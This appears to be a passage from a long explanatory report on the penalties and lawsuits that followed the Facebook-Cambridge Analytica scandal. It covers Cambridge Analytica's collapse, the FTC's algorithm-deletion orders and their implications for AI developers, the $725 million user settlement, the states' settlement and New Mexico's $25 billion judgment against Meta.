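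There is a serious argument for protecting directors in this way. Most work part-time and depend on managers for information, and few people would join a large company's board if one bad oversight decision could cost them everything they owned. Directors who feared that outcome might also refuse sensible risks. The argument is weaker for Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook, controlled most of the shareholder votes and could have afforded a very large personal payment.

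The deterrence condition applies to individuals as well as companies, but for an individual, F is the amount they expect to pay out of their own pocket. In the cases that have ended, that amount appears to have been close to zero for everyone except Sandberg, who had to cover some legal expenses. The executives did spend years in litigation and had to answer questions under oath, but that burden is small beside the $5.2 billion that Zuckerberg allegedly made from selling shares. He still faces the investors' claims in California and an attempt by the District of Columbia to hold him personally responsible.

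Future shareholders may find it harder to build a case like the one in Delaware. In March 2025 the state rewrote parts of its corporate law and, among other changes, narrowed the company records that shareholders can demand before they sue. Some companies had already left Delaware, complaining that its judges were biased against technology leaders, and Meta had said publicly that it might leave too. The panel that drafted the changes included former judges now working at law firms linked to Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

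## Penalties for Cambridge Analytica itself

Facebook could easily afford every penalty it has paid over the scandal, but Cambridge Analytica, which bought and used the data, soon had almost no assets left to pay penalties with. Regulators in Britain and the United States pursued the firm and its former chief executive until late 2020, and the only financial penalty they won was £21,170, including costs.

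### The collapse

Customers cancelled contracts with the firm and demanded refunds within weeks of the March 2018 newspaper stories, according to *Green v Group Ltd & Ors* (Norris, 2019), the High Court judgment that later wound up the British companies. The ICO had seized the firm's servers and accounting records, so staff could not finish projects and the companies stopped paying debts on time.

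Alexander Nix left the board of SCL Elections, the main trading company, on 30 April, according to Companies House's *SCL ELECTIONS LIMITED*. On 3 May a judge put six British companies into administration, though he came close to ordering immediate liquidation. The American company, Cambridge Analytica LLC, filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy the same month, in which a trustee sells the company's assets.

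The British administrators tried to sell the business. They emailed 18,000 potential buyers and received four offers, two of them derisory. A valuer put the equipment at £49,400, but the best offer was £12,200. The administrators dismissed the 61 staff on 22 May, and Norris ordered the companies into liquidation on 17 April 2019. Creditors were claiming about £8 million, and the group's own holding company, Emerdata, wanted about £6.4 million back. The best offer for the equipment would have covered less than a fifth of a penny for each pound claimed.

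### The prosecution of SCL Elections

The only criminal case against the firm arose from a request for personal data, not from the Facebook data. David Carroll, who taught media design in New York, asked the group in January 2017 for the data it held on him. It sent a spreadsheet but would not explain how it had produced the information. On 4 May 2018, the day after the companies entered administration, the ICO ordered SCL Elections to answer his request in full.

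SCL Elections was poorly placed to comply with the ICO's order because the ICO held the servers with Carroll's data, and within three weeks the company had no staff. The administrators decided that complying would cost the creditors too much and did nothing, so the ICO prosecuted. SCL Elections first pleaded not guilty, but changed its plea to guilty after the ICO argued that the company could have asked for the data back.

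On 9 January 2019, a London magistrates' court fined SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's sister firm, £15,000 for failing to comply with an enforcement notice (The Register, *Cambridge Analytica sister firm pleads guilty, fined £21k for failing to obey*, 2019). The court added £6,000 in costs and a £170 surcharge (Information Commissioner's Office, *SCL Elections prosecuted for failing to comply with enforcement notice*, 2019). Denham, the commissioner, called the case a warning that "there are consequences for ignoring the law".

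If anyone bore the consequences, it was the creditors, because the fine for disobeying the notice became an unsecured claim alongside unpaid suppliers' bills. Norris found no evidence that creditors would have done better if the administrators had obeyed the notice, so defying the regulator may have been cheaper even after a conviction. The ICO had also concluded by November 2018 that the group's serious breaches of data protection law justified a fine, but it never imposed one for them.

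### Why a larger fine would not have helped

A fine on an insolvent company mostly takes money from its other creditors. SCL Elections owed more than £928,000 to outsiders, including recruitment agencies, advertising suppliers and the tax authority, who had no say in the company's purchase of Kogan's data. Shareholders in a limited company can lose their investment but do not have to pay its debts.

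The prospect of a fine also deters a judgment-proof firm less. If a firm is worth £5 million, a £10 million fine threatens its owners as much as a £10 billion one. Carroll's lawyers suggested that people whose data the group held might have claims worth £43 billion, thousands of times the creditors' total claims.

The collapse was a severe punishment, and if the firm had foreseen it in 2014, it might have turned Kogan down. But the firm collapsed because a whistleblower and journalists drove its customers away. It had kept trading for ten months after the ICO opened its inquiry in May 2017. Norris remarked that in that time the government never used its power to ask a court to close the companies in the public interest, which it can do whether or not a company can pay a fine.

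### The FTC's orders

The FTC could not fine Cambridge Analytica for a first deception, but it could still issue an order. It served its July 2019 complaint on the firm's New York office and on the bankruptcy trustee, and received no answer. Commissioner Noah Phillips explained in *Opinion of the Commission* that, because no one had answered, the agency's rules allowed it to treat the allegations as facts. All five commissioners voted for the order. They issued it on 25 November 2019 and announced it on 6 December, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case* (2019).

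The FTC's *Final Order* runs until at least November 2039 and requires no payment. It forbids the company from misleading people about how it handles their data. It also covers a second deception, about the company's membership in Privacy Shield, a framework that let American companies receive personal data from the European Union. Cambridge Analytica's certification lapsed in May 2018, but the claim of membership stayed on its website until at least 27 November, more than six months after the firm went bankrupt.

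Bankruptcy made the order hard to apply. The FTC had planned to give the trustee duties over the firm's records, but it gave those duties to the company instead to avoid needing the bankruptcy court's permission. The order's practical effect was unclear because the company had already closed, according to The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining*.

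Nix and Kogan agreed to settle in July 2019, and the FTC gave final approval that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Approves Settlement With Former Cambridge Analytica CEO* (2019). The terms in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* include no payment. For 20 years, neither man may mislead people about how he collects or uses their data, and both must keep records so that the agency can check. Each violation could cost up to $42,530, according to the FTC. That threat was almost meaningless against the insolvent company, but it still has force against two people who need to earn a living.

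### The ban on Nix

Britain's Insolvency Service (2020) disqualified Nix as a company director for seven years. The ban took effect on 5 October 2020 and bars him from promoting, forming or managing a company without a court's permission, according to National Technology News' *Former Cambridge Analytica boss gets 7-year disqualification*. The law allows bans of up to 15 years. Breaking a ban is a crime, as the Insolvency Service's *Maximum 15-year ban for fake insolvency practitioner* explains.

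The service banned Nix for letting SCL Elections or associated companies advertise "potentially unethical services", not for misusing Facebook data. The services advertised included bribery stings and campaigns to discourage people from voting. Nix did not dispute that he had allowed this. A television documentary in March 2018 had shown him apparently acknowledging such tactics.

A ban on being a director has some advantages over a fine. A director must serve it personally, whereas insurers paid the $190 million for Facebook's directors. Winding up a failed company does not stop the people behind it from starting another, but a ban makes that harder. An executive who expects to keep running businesses could also care more about a seven-year ban than about a fine on the company.

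Nix's ban began more than five years after Kogan's last transfer, and it does not stop him from working for a company that other people manage. It also resulted partly from the firm's failure. Administrators of an insolvent British company must examine the conduct of everyone who was a director in the previous three years, a review that directors of solvent companies do not automatically face. The ICO had separately referred SCL Elections and its directors to the Insolvency Service.

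### Deleting the algorithms

The FTC's order gave Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan ten days to destroy the Facebook data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. The requirement to destroy the algorithms, which lawyers call model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, has had the longest influence of any part of the order.

Deleting the data alone would have left the firm with much of what it had paid for, because Kogan's algorithm could still have scored anyone whose likes the firm obtained later. According to Digiday, the remedy generally covers algorithms as well because an algorithm keeps the benefit of its training data after the company deletes the data.

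Haislmaier (2021), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, described a settlement with the photo-storage company Everalbum as apparently the first of this kind. The Cambridge Analytica order came more than a year earlier, but Everalbum was the first case to threaten technology that a working company was selling. Everalbum had added facial recognition to its Ever app in 2017, turned it on by default, and used customers' photos to develop face recognition software for other businesses. The FTC ordered it to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Consent Order Provides Insight on Conspicuous Disclosure* reported that 75 per cent of users given a real choice turned facial recognition on, so Everalbum could probably have built much the same product lawfully by asking for consent.

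The agency has since used the remedy against very different businesses:

| Company | Date | Alleged conduct | What it had to delete | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Facial recognition without proper consent; kept photos after promising to delete them | Photos from closed accounts, face data collected without consent, and models built from users' photos | None |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its Kurbo app | 2022 | Collected children's data without parents' consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it | $1.5 million |
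| Edmodo, a classroom platform | 2023 | Collected pupils' data without valid consent | Models and algorithms built from that data | $6 million, suspended because it could not pay |
| Ring, Amazon's doorbell company | 2023 | Let staff view customers' private videos and used the videos to train algorithms | Videos, and models derived from those that staff wrongly reviewed | $5.8 million |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Images, and models and algorithms derived from them | None |
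| Avast, a security software firm | 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising to protect privacy | The data it had transferred for sale, and algorithms derived from it | $16.5 million |
| Gravy Analytics and Venntel, data brokers | 2025 | Sold sensitive location data without proper consent | Past location data and products built from it, with exceptions | None |

Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy and Edmodo had stopped operating in the United States, but the FTC could still demand deletion from both. A fine would have collected little or nothing from Edmodo. The FTC's main complaint against Rite Aid was that it had used the technology carelessly, so the case extended the remedy beyond companies that deceived people to get their data.

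### What deletion costs an AI developer

The algorithm was a sideline for most of these companies, but an AI developer's model is usually its product, and training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that has to delete its model loses that investment, along with its sales until it can train a replacement, while its competitors keep their models.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training and includes a dataset that it should have licensed for $10 million. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that it will have to delete the model, its expected loss is $125 million, more than 12 times what it saved. To order deletion, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the developer's gain, which was the hardest part of judging Facebook's $5 billion penalty.

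The remedy can also be badly out of proportion, because "in whole or in part", read literally, covers a model in which only one training example in a million was unlawful. Regulators may therefore hesitate to use it against a company whose model has millions of innocent customers. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook did not require the company to destroy its advertising algorithms, although settlements announced the same day required Nix and Kogan to destroy the algorithms they had developed. The threat also gives developers a strong reason to keep poor records of their training data, since a regulator has to show that the unlawful data went into the model.

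Delay weakens a deletion order faster than it weakens a fine, because models go out of date. The order against Cambridge Analytica came four and a half years after Kogan finished supplying the data. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer face recognition model that used none of the app users' photos. If the hypothetical developer had replaced its $500 million model before the order arrived, deletion would cost it almost nothing, and it would keep whatever the model had earned.

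### Proof, copies and traces

The FTC has no simple way to check that a company has deleted a file everywhere, so it relied on written statements from Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan, sworn under penalty of perjury. The threat of a perjury charge was stronger than any threat behind the certificates of deletion Facebook had collected from Kogan and the firm. Phillips found that, despite those certificates, other people or companies still had the data, or models based on it.

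The order bound the company and people acting with it who knew about the order. The company had to name everyone who had received a copy of the data from it, but it did not have to get the data back. Thieves took five of the firm's laptops on the day the administrators dismissed the staff. A security expert working with Carroll suspected that former employees could still reach the firm's cloud storage for a time, though Norris called this speculation. The order against Rite Aid went further and required the company to tell outside firms that had received its images to delete them. Neither order's approach would work well for an AI model that a developer has published for anyone to download, because the developer does not know who has copies.

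Kogan's algorithm was small and came from one source, so it was clear what had to be deleted. A large AI model learns from many sources. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers a little at a time, and no identifiable group of them holds the contribution of a single dataset. The reliable way to remove that contribution is to retrain the model without the data, which costs nearly as much as the original training. A developer can reduce this cost by dividing its data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them, but the combined system usually performs worse than a single model trained on all the data.

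Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, alter a finished model until it behaves as if it had not been trained on the data. Researchers have often recovered the supposedly removed knowledge with a little further training, so a regulator could not safely accept test results as proof that it is gone. If the developer has used the model's output to train other models, those also derive partly from the data.

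The FTC's legal power to order deletion is fairly untested as well. Phillips relied on Supreme Court decisions from the 1950s and 1960s that let the agency write orders broad enough to prevent similar violations. But Cambridge Analytica never responded, and every company in the table settled. A developer ordered to delete a frontier model would have far more reason to contest the order.

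## The users' class action and the states' settlement

The users whose data Kogan collected received nothing from the American cases described so far. They had to sue Facebook themselves, and were paid an average of about $29 each only in late 2025. In 2019 Chopra told the state attorneys general that the matter was now up to them, but most settled only in August 2026, as part of a deal mainly about children's safety.

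### Had users agreed to it?

Users across the country sued in 2018, and the courts combined their suits before Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco. Facebook argued that people have no privacy claim over information they share with social media contacts. In a 2019 ruling quoted in MediaPost's *Court Restores D.C. Charges Against Meta*, Chhabria wrote that "Facebook's argument could not be more wrong." He held that people can share something with friends and still have a privacy interest in it.

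Facebook's other main defence was that users had consented to the sharing. At that early stage, Chhabria would not dismiss the claims about friends' data brought by users who had joined before 2009, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023). The users' lawyers later obtained evidence that they said might show newer members had not consented either.

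A claim under the Video Privacy Protection Act also survived. This 1988 law limits when companies can disclose which videos their customers watch, and it lets a court award at least $2,500 per person. For 250 million users that would be $625 billion, which, like the FTC's $38 trillion maximum, was not a realistic amount. Some users later objected that the settlement was tiny compared with that sum. Chhabria answered that they had ignored most of the legal risks and the difficulty of proving the claim.

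### $725 million, or about $29 each

Meta agreed on 22 December 2022 to pay $725 million to settle the users' class action. The settlement covered everyone in the United States who had used Facebook since 24 May 2007, whether or not Kogan's app had collected their data. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook's $725 Million Cambridge Analytica Deal Gets Final OK* (2023) put the class at 250 to 280 million people.

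Notices reached more than 93 per cent of a target audience of 253 million. By the final hearing in September 2023, the lawyers had counted 17.7 million valid claims, with several million more to process, according to Top Class Actions. That was about 7 per cent of the target audience, but Chhabria said he was "blown away" by the number.

The table shows where the money went, based partly on the *Order Awarding Attorneys' Fees, Expenses, and Service Awards* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023).

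| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $725 million |
| Users' lawyers, fees | $180.4 million |
| Users' lawyers, expenses | $4.0 million |
| Eight users who represented the class | $15,000 each |
| Left for users, before administration costs | about $540 million |
| Average payment | $29.42 |

These figures imply roughly 18 million payments. If all 253 million people had claimed, each would have received about $2.

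Chhabria approved the settlement in October 2023, but appeals delayed the payments until the Ninth Circuit upheld his decision in February 2025. The first payments went out that autumn, 11 years after Kogan collected most of the data. AARP's *Second Batch of Facebook User Privacy Settlement Payments Have Begun* gave the range as $4.89 to $38.36. A second round, to divide the uncashed money among people who had cashed their first payment, was due in June 2026, according to FOX 13 News' *Facebook class-action privacy settlement*.

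The size of a payment depended only on how many months the person had kept an active account. Payments could not be based on the harm each person had suffered, because Meta lacked the records to tell the court which outside companies had seen a particular user's information, or how often. Someone whose profile went to Cambridge Analytica therefore received the same amount as someone whose profile did not, if they had used Facebook for equally long. Chhabria accepted months of use as a reasonable substitute because Meta confirmed that longer use generally meant more exposure to outside companies.

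Other objectors complained that the fund was too small for a company of Meta's size. It equaled a little over two days of Meta's 2022 revenue of $116.6 billion. Chhabria replied that Meta's wealth was not directly relevant to what the users could expect to win. He added that any decision on punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, would have to take the FTC's $5 billion penalty into account. A company that has already paid a large penalty can therefore use it to argue for paying less in a later case.

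### The sanction, and what Facebook knew about other apps

Facebook made the users' case slower and more expensive than necessary. In February 2023, after the parties had settled but before he approved the deal, Judge Chhabria punished the company and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, for obstructing the exchange of evidence. Kint quotes the judge's finding of a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the users so that they would settle for less.

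The sanction was $925,078.51, about four minutes of Meta's 2022 revenue. If the obstruction had lowered the settlement by 1 per cent, it would have saved Meta $7.25 million, nearly eight times as much. Chhabria subtracted the sanction from the fees the fund owed the users' lawyers, so the money went to the users, at about five cents each. But he also cited Facebook's "aggressive approach to litigation" among the risks that justified paying those lawyers a quarter of the fund. They had worked nearly 150,000 hours by May 2023.

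Some of the evidence concerned apps other than Kogan's. Weeks after the scandal broke, Zuckerberg promised Congress that Facebook would investigate every app that had been able to collect large amounts of user data. Meta fought to keep an internal report on that investigation sealed, and the report became public only about five years later. According to Kint, it showed that tens of thousands of developers with links to countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had been able to access user data.

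The report is relevant to how much Facebook gained from its open platform and how little it knew about who used it. Access does not prove misuse, though, and most of those developers may have built ordinary games and quizzes. Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told* reports that in New Mexico's trial in September 2026, a former Facebook employee told jurors that executives' anger over the cost, and pressure to finish, had weakened the investigation.

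### The states' $459 million

Connecticut led the states' joint investigation of Facebook's data sharing. In November 2025 it advertised for law firms that could sue Meta on its behalf, and possibly for other states, over a period of up to six years (Swift and Dinzeo, 2025, *Meta faces possible privacy suit from Conn. over Cambridge Analytica case*). A month later, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, complained that Meta was "unwilling to step up and do the right thing" (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Connecticut Keeps Heat on Meta Over Facebook Privacy Lapse*).

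Meta paid eight months later, during a trial on separate claims that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked and had lied about the danger. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and the parties settled on 26 August. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved the deal with the 29 states in the case the same day.

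Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, or $17.1 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept comparable terms, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $17.1 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It must also limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, block their access overnight, estimate users' ages and pay for an independent auditor. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

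News reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because the deal contains two settlements with different members. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories in the children's settlement, 51 in all, although some reports give 52. The Cambridge Analytica settlement covers 46 states and two territories. New Mexico joined neither settlement and won its $25 billion judgment two months later.

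Meta agreed to pay $459,293,017.80 to settle the Cambridge Analytica claims, an average of about $9.6 million per state or territory. An exhibit to the agreement sets each share. Colorado gets $11.4 million, about 2.5 per cent of the total, but has less than 2 per cent of the country's people, so the states did not divide the money by population alone. The total is less than a tenth of the FTC's penalty and about one day of Meta's 2024 revenue. At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, it is equivalent to about $146 million in 2014.

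The users whose data Kogan took will probably receive none of this money directly. Massachusetts plans to spend its payments from both settlements on young people's mental health, after-school programmes and similar work, and to put a portion into its general budget, according to the Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta*.

### Claims nobody knows about yet

In return, the states agreed to release Meta "fully, finally, and forever" from all claims related to Cambridge Analytica, including claims they do not know or suspect exist, even if they overlooked them through ignorance or negligence. If proof emerges next year that Facebook's executives lied about the affair, these states cannot sue over it.

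The FTC's narrower 2019 release let the agency sue over newly discovered deceptions that did not violate the 2012 order, but the states kept no such right on this subject. The states' release may also extend beyond Kogan's app. Colorado and Connecticut both describe the claims they settled as concerning Facebook's sharing of user data with third parties "like Cambridge Analytica", which could include many of the developers in the company's internal report.

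### The District of Columbia's two suits

The District of Columbia's attorney general, Karl Racine, sued Facebook in 2018, and that case shows what the states risked by going to court. Racine relied on the District's consumer protection law, which does not always require proof that a company meant to mislead anyone. Racine's office made three claims:

- Facebook's privacy settings suggested that users controlled who saw their information, although their friends' apps could collect it.
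- Its policies said it could audit apps to keep users safe, although it did little to check on them.
- It waited until April 2018 to tell users about a sale of their data that it had learned of in 2015.

Judge Maurice Ross threw out the case in June 2023 without a trial. He reasoned that Facebook's policies had accurately described how friends' data was shared, so they could not have misled a reasonable person. He also held that Facebook had never guaranteed how it would police apps and had no duty to tell users about the leak. The District's only expert witness, Florian Schaub, had studied whether ordinary users could understand Facebook's disclosures. Ross called part of Schaub's analysis "a lot of mumbo jumbo" and had excluded him as a witness before the June ruling.

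The appeals court reversed both decisions on 31 July 2025. Ross had required "clear and convincing" evidence, the standard for fraud. In *District of Columbia v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals held that a claim of unintentional deception needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The District had alleged that Facebook misled people unintentionally, which is less damning than an allegation of intentional deception but easier to prove.

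The judges did not decide whether Facebook had misled anyone. But they noted that small print does not always excuse a prominent claim that misleads people. This may help the District, because Facebook's defence rests on policies that few people read, while users did see the privacy settings. MLex's *DC judge allows District's witness to testify in Cambridge Analytica suit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 another judge, Robert Okun, allowed Schaub to testify.

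Racine also wanted to hold Zuckerberg personally responsible, but Ross refused to add him to the case because Racine had waited too long. Racine sued him separately in 2022. Zuckerberg argued that the District could not split its claims between two suits, that earlier rulings barred this one, and that the court had no power over him. Judge Darlene Soltys rejected all three arguments in spring 2026, as Mealey's *Zuckerberg's Dismissal Motion Denied In Facebook Data-Sharing Lawsuit* (2026) reported. She found that the District had alleged enough to show that Zuckerberg "himself contributed to and caused" misleading statements about privacy, according to MLex's *DC judge denies Zuckerberg's bid to dismiss DC Cambridge Analytica suit* (2026).

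Kint wrote that the August settlement ended these suits, and so did Beckedahl (2026) in the German commentary *Meta beerdigt Cambridge Analytica-Verantwortung* ("Meta buries responsibility for Cambridge Analytica"). They were probably wrong. The office of Brian Schwalb, Racine's successor, confirmed that the District's case was continuing, according to *Meta Deal Faces New Mexico-Sized Hole Linked to Cambridge Analytica*, a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. The confusion may have arisen because the District signed the children's settlement, but its announcement, reposted in Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026), did not mention Cambridge Analytica. Neither suit had publicly reached a trial or a settlement by 5 December 2026.

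### Was the money worth the evidence?

The states had good reasons to settle, but the ones Colorado and California gave concern children. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the deal went "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, stressed in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) that Meta would have to change its products within months. Colorado and Connecticut gave no separate reason for settling the Cambridge Analytica claims, and California's announcement did not mention those claims.

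The best argument for that part of the deal is the District's experience. Its case has lasted eight years, and for two of those years the District had lost. Most of the states would have been starting a lawsuit in 2026 over events from 2014, with older witnesses and against a defendant that a judge had already punished for obstruction. Even Kint, who criticised the deal, accepted that litigation is expensive, slow and unpredictable.

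Critics mainly object that the public lost the chance to hear evidence. Beckedahl argued that Meta had paid to end the disclosures just before they could have consequences for it. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, would have preferred the Oakland trial to continue so that people could learn what Meta knew and when. She told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that Meta had settled to avoid damaging documents and Zuckerberg's testimony. If she is right, the states settled when their bargaining position was strongest, which may be why Meta agreed to pay over Cambridge Analytica as well.

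Others objected to the new duties. *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (Greene, 2026) pointed out that Meta will have to estimate the age of every user, including adults. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects Meta to collect much more data on people as a result, although the deal also settles a privacy scandal.

Only part of the evidence was lost. Investors in California and the District can still demand documents and question witnesses, and New Mexico has already put some of the evidence before a jury. The release of unknown claims is harder to defend, because Meta could search its own files before deciding what those claims were worth, while the states knew only what their investigation had found. Still, companies pay more for a final settlement, and Meta might have refused to settle without one.

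## New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

New Mexico was the only state to take Facebook to trial over Cambridge Analytica. In October 2026 a judge in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, more than 50 times the total that 46 other states and two territories had accepted two months earlier. Meta says it will appeal, and some of its arguments could considerably reduce the award.

### From the complaint to the verdict

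New Mexico sued in 2021, when Hector Balderas was its attorney general, under the state's Unfair Practices Act. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each violation, but only if it was wilful. The state therefore had to prove more than the District of Columbia, which alleges only unintentional deception. The case began with privacy and later grew to cover what Facebook had told the public about harmful posts, according to Meta's quarterly report to investors, as summarised in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026).

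Meta argued unsuccessfully that the users' $725 million settlement barred the state's case. The users had given up their own claims to compensation, but a civil penalty belongs to the state, which was not a party to their settlement. Raúl Torrez, who succeeded Balderas in 2023, also stayed out of the states' settlement of August 2026. The trial opened a few weeks later and was the state's third against Meta in seven months (Law360, *NM Again Hauls Meta To Trial, This Time Over Privacy*).

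Over two weeks, jurors considered public statements by Zuckerberg, Sandberg and other executives on five subjects: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, whether Facebook enforced its rules equally, and the investigation of apps it promised after the scandal. Facebook's lawyers replied that the evidence was outdated, that in five years the state had found only one other data breach, and that the company had changed its policies since 2021 and removed 99 per cent of the posts that broke its rules (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*).

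On 25 September the jury found wilful violations on all five subjects and an "unconscionable" practice on each, meaning that Facebook took advantage of people's lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree. The state won on 31 of the jury's 34 questions, according to *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026). Its main loss concerned Facebook's claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

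The other American cases against Facebook over the scandal have settled or are still pending, so this was the first jury to decide whether the company had deceived the public. Its verdict seems to conflict with Judge Ross's 2023 ruling in the District of Columbia that Facebook's policies could not have misled a reasonable person. But Ross was mostly reading the company's written policies, while the New Mexico jurors were judging its executives' public statements, and far more people hear a chief executive's promise than read a 9,100-word data policy.

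### How the sum was built

The state argued that Facebook's statements had deceived all of New Mexico's roughly 2.1 million people, whether or not they used Facebook. Jurors accepted this for some of the statements and counted 2.1 million violations for each, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). They counted 43,899,720 violations across the 26 statements they found deceptive, an average of about 1.7 million each, so they must have counted fewer for others. The five unconscionable practices brought the total to 43,899,725, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026).

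Judge Francis Mathew decided that the evidence justified the full $5,000 per violation, which made $219.5 billion. He cited the number of wilful violations, how long they went on, the range of subjects, the size of the audience and the part played by senior leaders (Vanian, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico*). He then reduced the total to $25 billion.

| | Total | Per violation |
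|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | $219.5 billion | $5,000 |
| State's request | $35 billion to $40 billion | about $800 to $910 |
| Judge's award | $25 billion | about $570 |
| Meta's highest proposal | $3.45 billion | about $79 |
| Meta's lowest proposal | $345 million | about $8 |

Meta's range comes from a 1 October hearing, which Law360 covered in *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. For comparison, the FTC's 2019 settlement came to $5.56 per violation, with about 20 times as many violations counted.

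News reports of the order quote Mathew at length on why Meta deserved the maximum, but give no reason for the cut of almost 90 per cent. The most likely explanation is the coming appeal. Even the state had asked for less than a fifth of the maximum, and Meta's lawyers had warned that an award ten times their own figure would be unconstitutional. The rate of $570 also looks like a round total divided by the number of violations. If so, Mathew never settled on a penalty for each deception, and an appeal court that lowers the count will have no agreed rate to apply to the new number.

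The award is huge for one state, at about $11,900 per resident, but less remarkable relative to Meta's revenue. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September, so $25 billion is about 36 days' worth. The FTC's $5 billion penalty was about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Meta has grown so much that a penalty five times as large is about the same share of its annual revenue.

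Users get nothing from the judgment, though Torrez said they could still bring their own claims. The state constitution reserves such penalties for school buildings and other capital projects, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). Torrez also wants legislators to rewrite the Unfair Practices Act, because its $5,000 cap has not risen with inflation in more than 50 years. A higher cap would matter in smaller cases, but in this one Mathew used only about 11 per cent of what the existing cap allowed.

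### What Facebook's leaders knew

The 26 statements covered more than 11 years, and Zuckerberg and Sandberg made many of them. Mathew found that Facebook kept making these promises after its employees, researchers and senior staff had concluded that it could not keep them. Mathew also found that Zuckerberg knew of the deception. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that users could not check what Facebook told them about access to their data, and that the company took advantage of this.

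Mathew cited a private email about a change to privacy settings, in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their settings, "but obviously don't encourage it". The judge also described a "song sheet", prepared under senior leaders' supervision to coordinate the public response to the scandal. Valdes-Rodriguez, who writes an openly partisan newsletter, quotes the judge's conclusion that the false statements were "part of a coherent strategy designed to mislead the public" (*Meet the New Mexico Judge Who Just Ordered META to Pay*, 2026).

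The song sheet proves little by itself, since any large company in a crisis tries to make its executives say the same thing. The email is better evidence because it shows that the chief executive hoped users would leave a setting alone. Both are damaging because of the finding that the leaders knew their promises were false.

Mathew made these findings after a trial in which Facebook could challenge the evidence, so they deserve more weight than the allegations that the FTC and the SEC settled. Appeal courts also tend to defer to trial courts on facts. But the reported findings concern Facebook's promises to the public and do not establish when Zuckerberg first learned that Kogan had sold users' data, which remains an open question in the investors' case in California. The New Mexico judgment is against Meta alone, so neither Zuckerberg nor Sandberg has to pay any of it.

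### The investigation of other apps

More than 18.1 million of the violations, about 41 per cent, concerned Facebook's response to the scandal. If each violation carried the average penalty, that response accounts for about $10.3 billion of the award, twice what the FTC collected in total. The largest part of the judgment is therefore for promises that Facebook made after newspapers exposed the leak.

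Facebook promised in 2018 to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who had misused data and tell everyone affected. Mathew found that the company knew at the time that it could not do this thoroughly. It had kept poor records and had not vetted developers when it gave them access, so it could not trace where the data had gone or force anyone to delete it.

He also found that the investigation Facebook did carry out was "willfully ineffective". Senior leaders pressed staff to keep costs down, and a former employee had told the jury much the same. The investigators used poor techniques, Facebook had only weak means of enforcing its rules against developers, and the company worried about setting a precedent for future investigations.

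According to Hendricks, Facebook notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Yet apps linked to misuse had reached the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans, about half the state's population. Torrez thinks the Cambridge Analytica leak affected about 350,000 New Mexicans, and his office plans to work with the court to notify them, more than eight years after the scandal broke.

These findings weaken Facebook's argument that the state could find only one other breach. An investigation that closely examines only a few apps will find few breaches, and the state depended heavily on Facebook's own records. The findings do not prove that there were many more cases like Kogan's, since an app linked to misuse may not have misused every user's data. Facebook's poor records, which had ruled out harm-based payments in the users' class action, helped New Mexico prove that Facebook's promise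 was false.

### Did anybody hear the statements?

Meta's lawyer Matthew Nicholson told the judge that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw or heard the statements, or was harmed by them. This is a weak objection to the finding that Facebook broke the law, because the Unfair Practices Act covers false statements that may mislead or tend to mislead people. The state did not have to show that anyone had relied on them.

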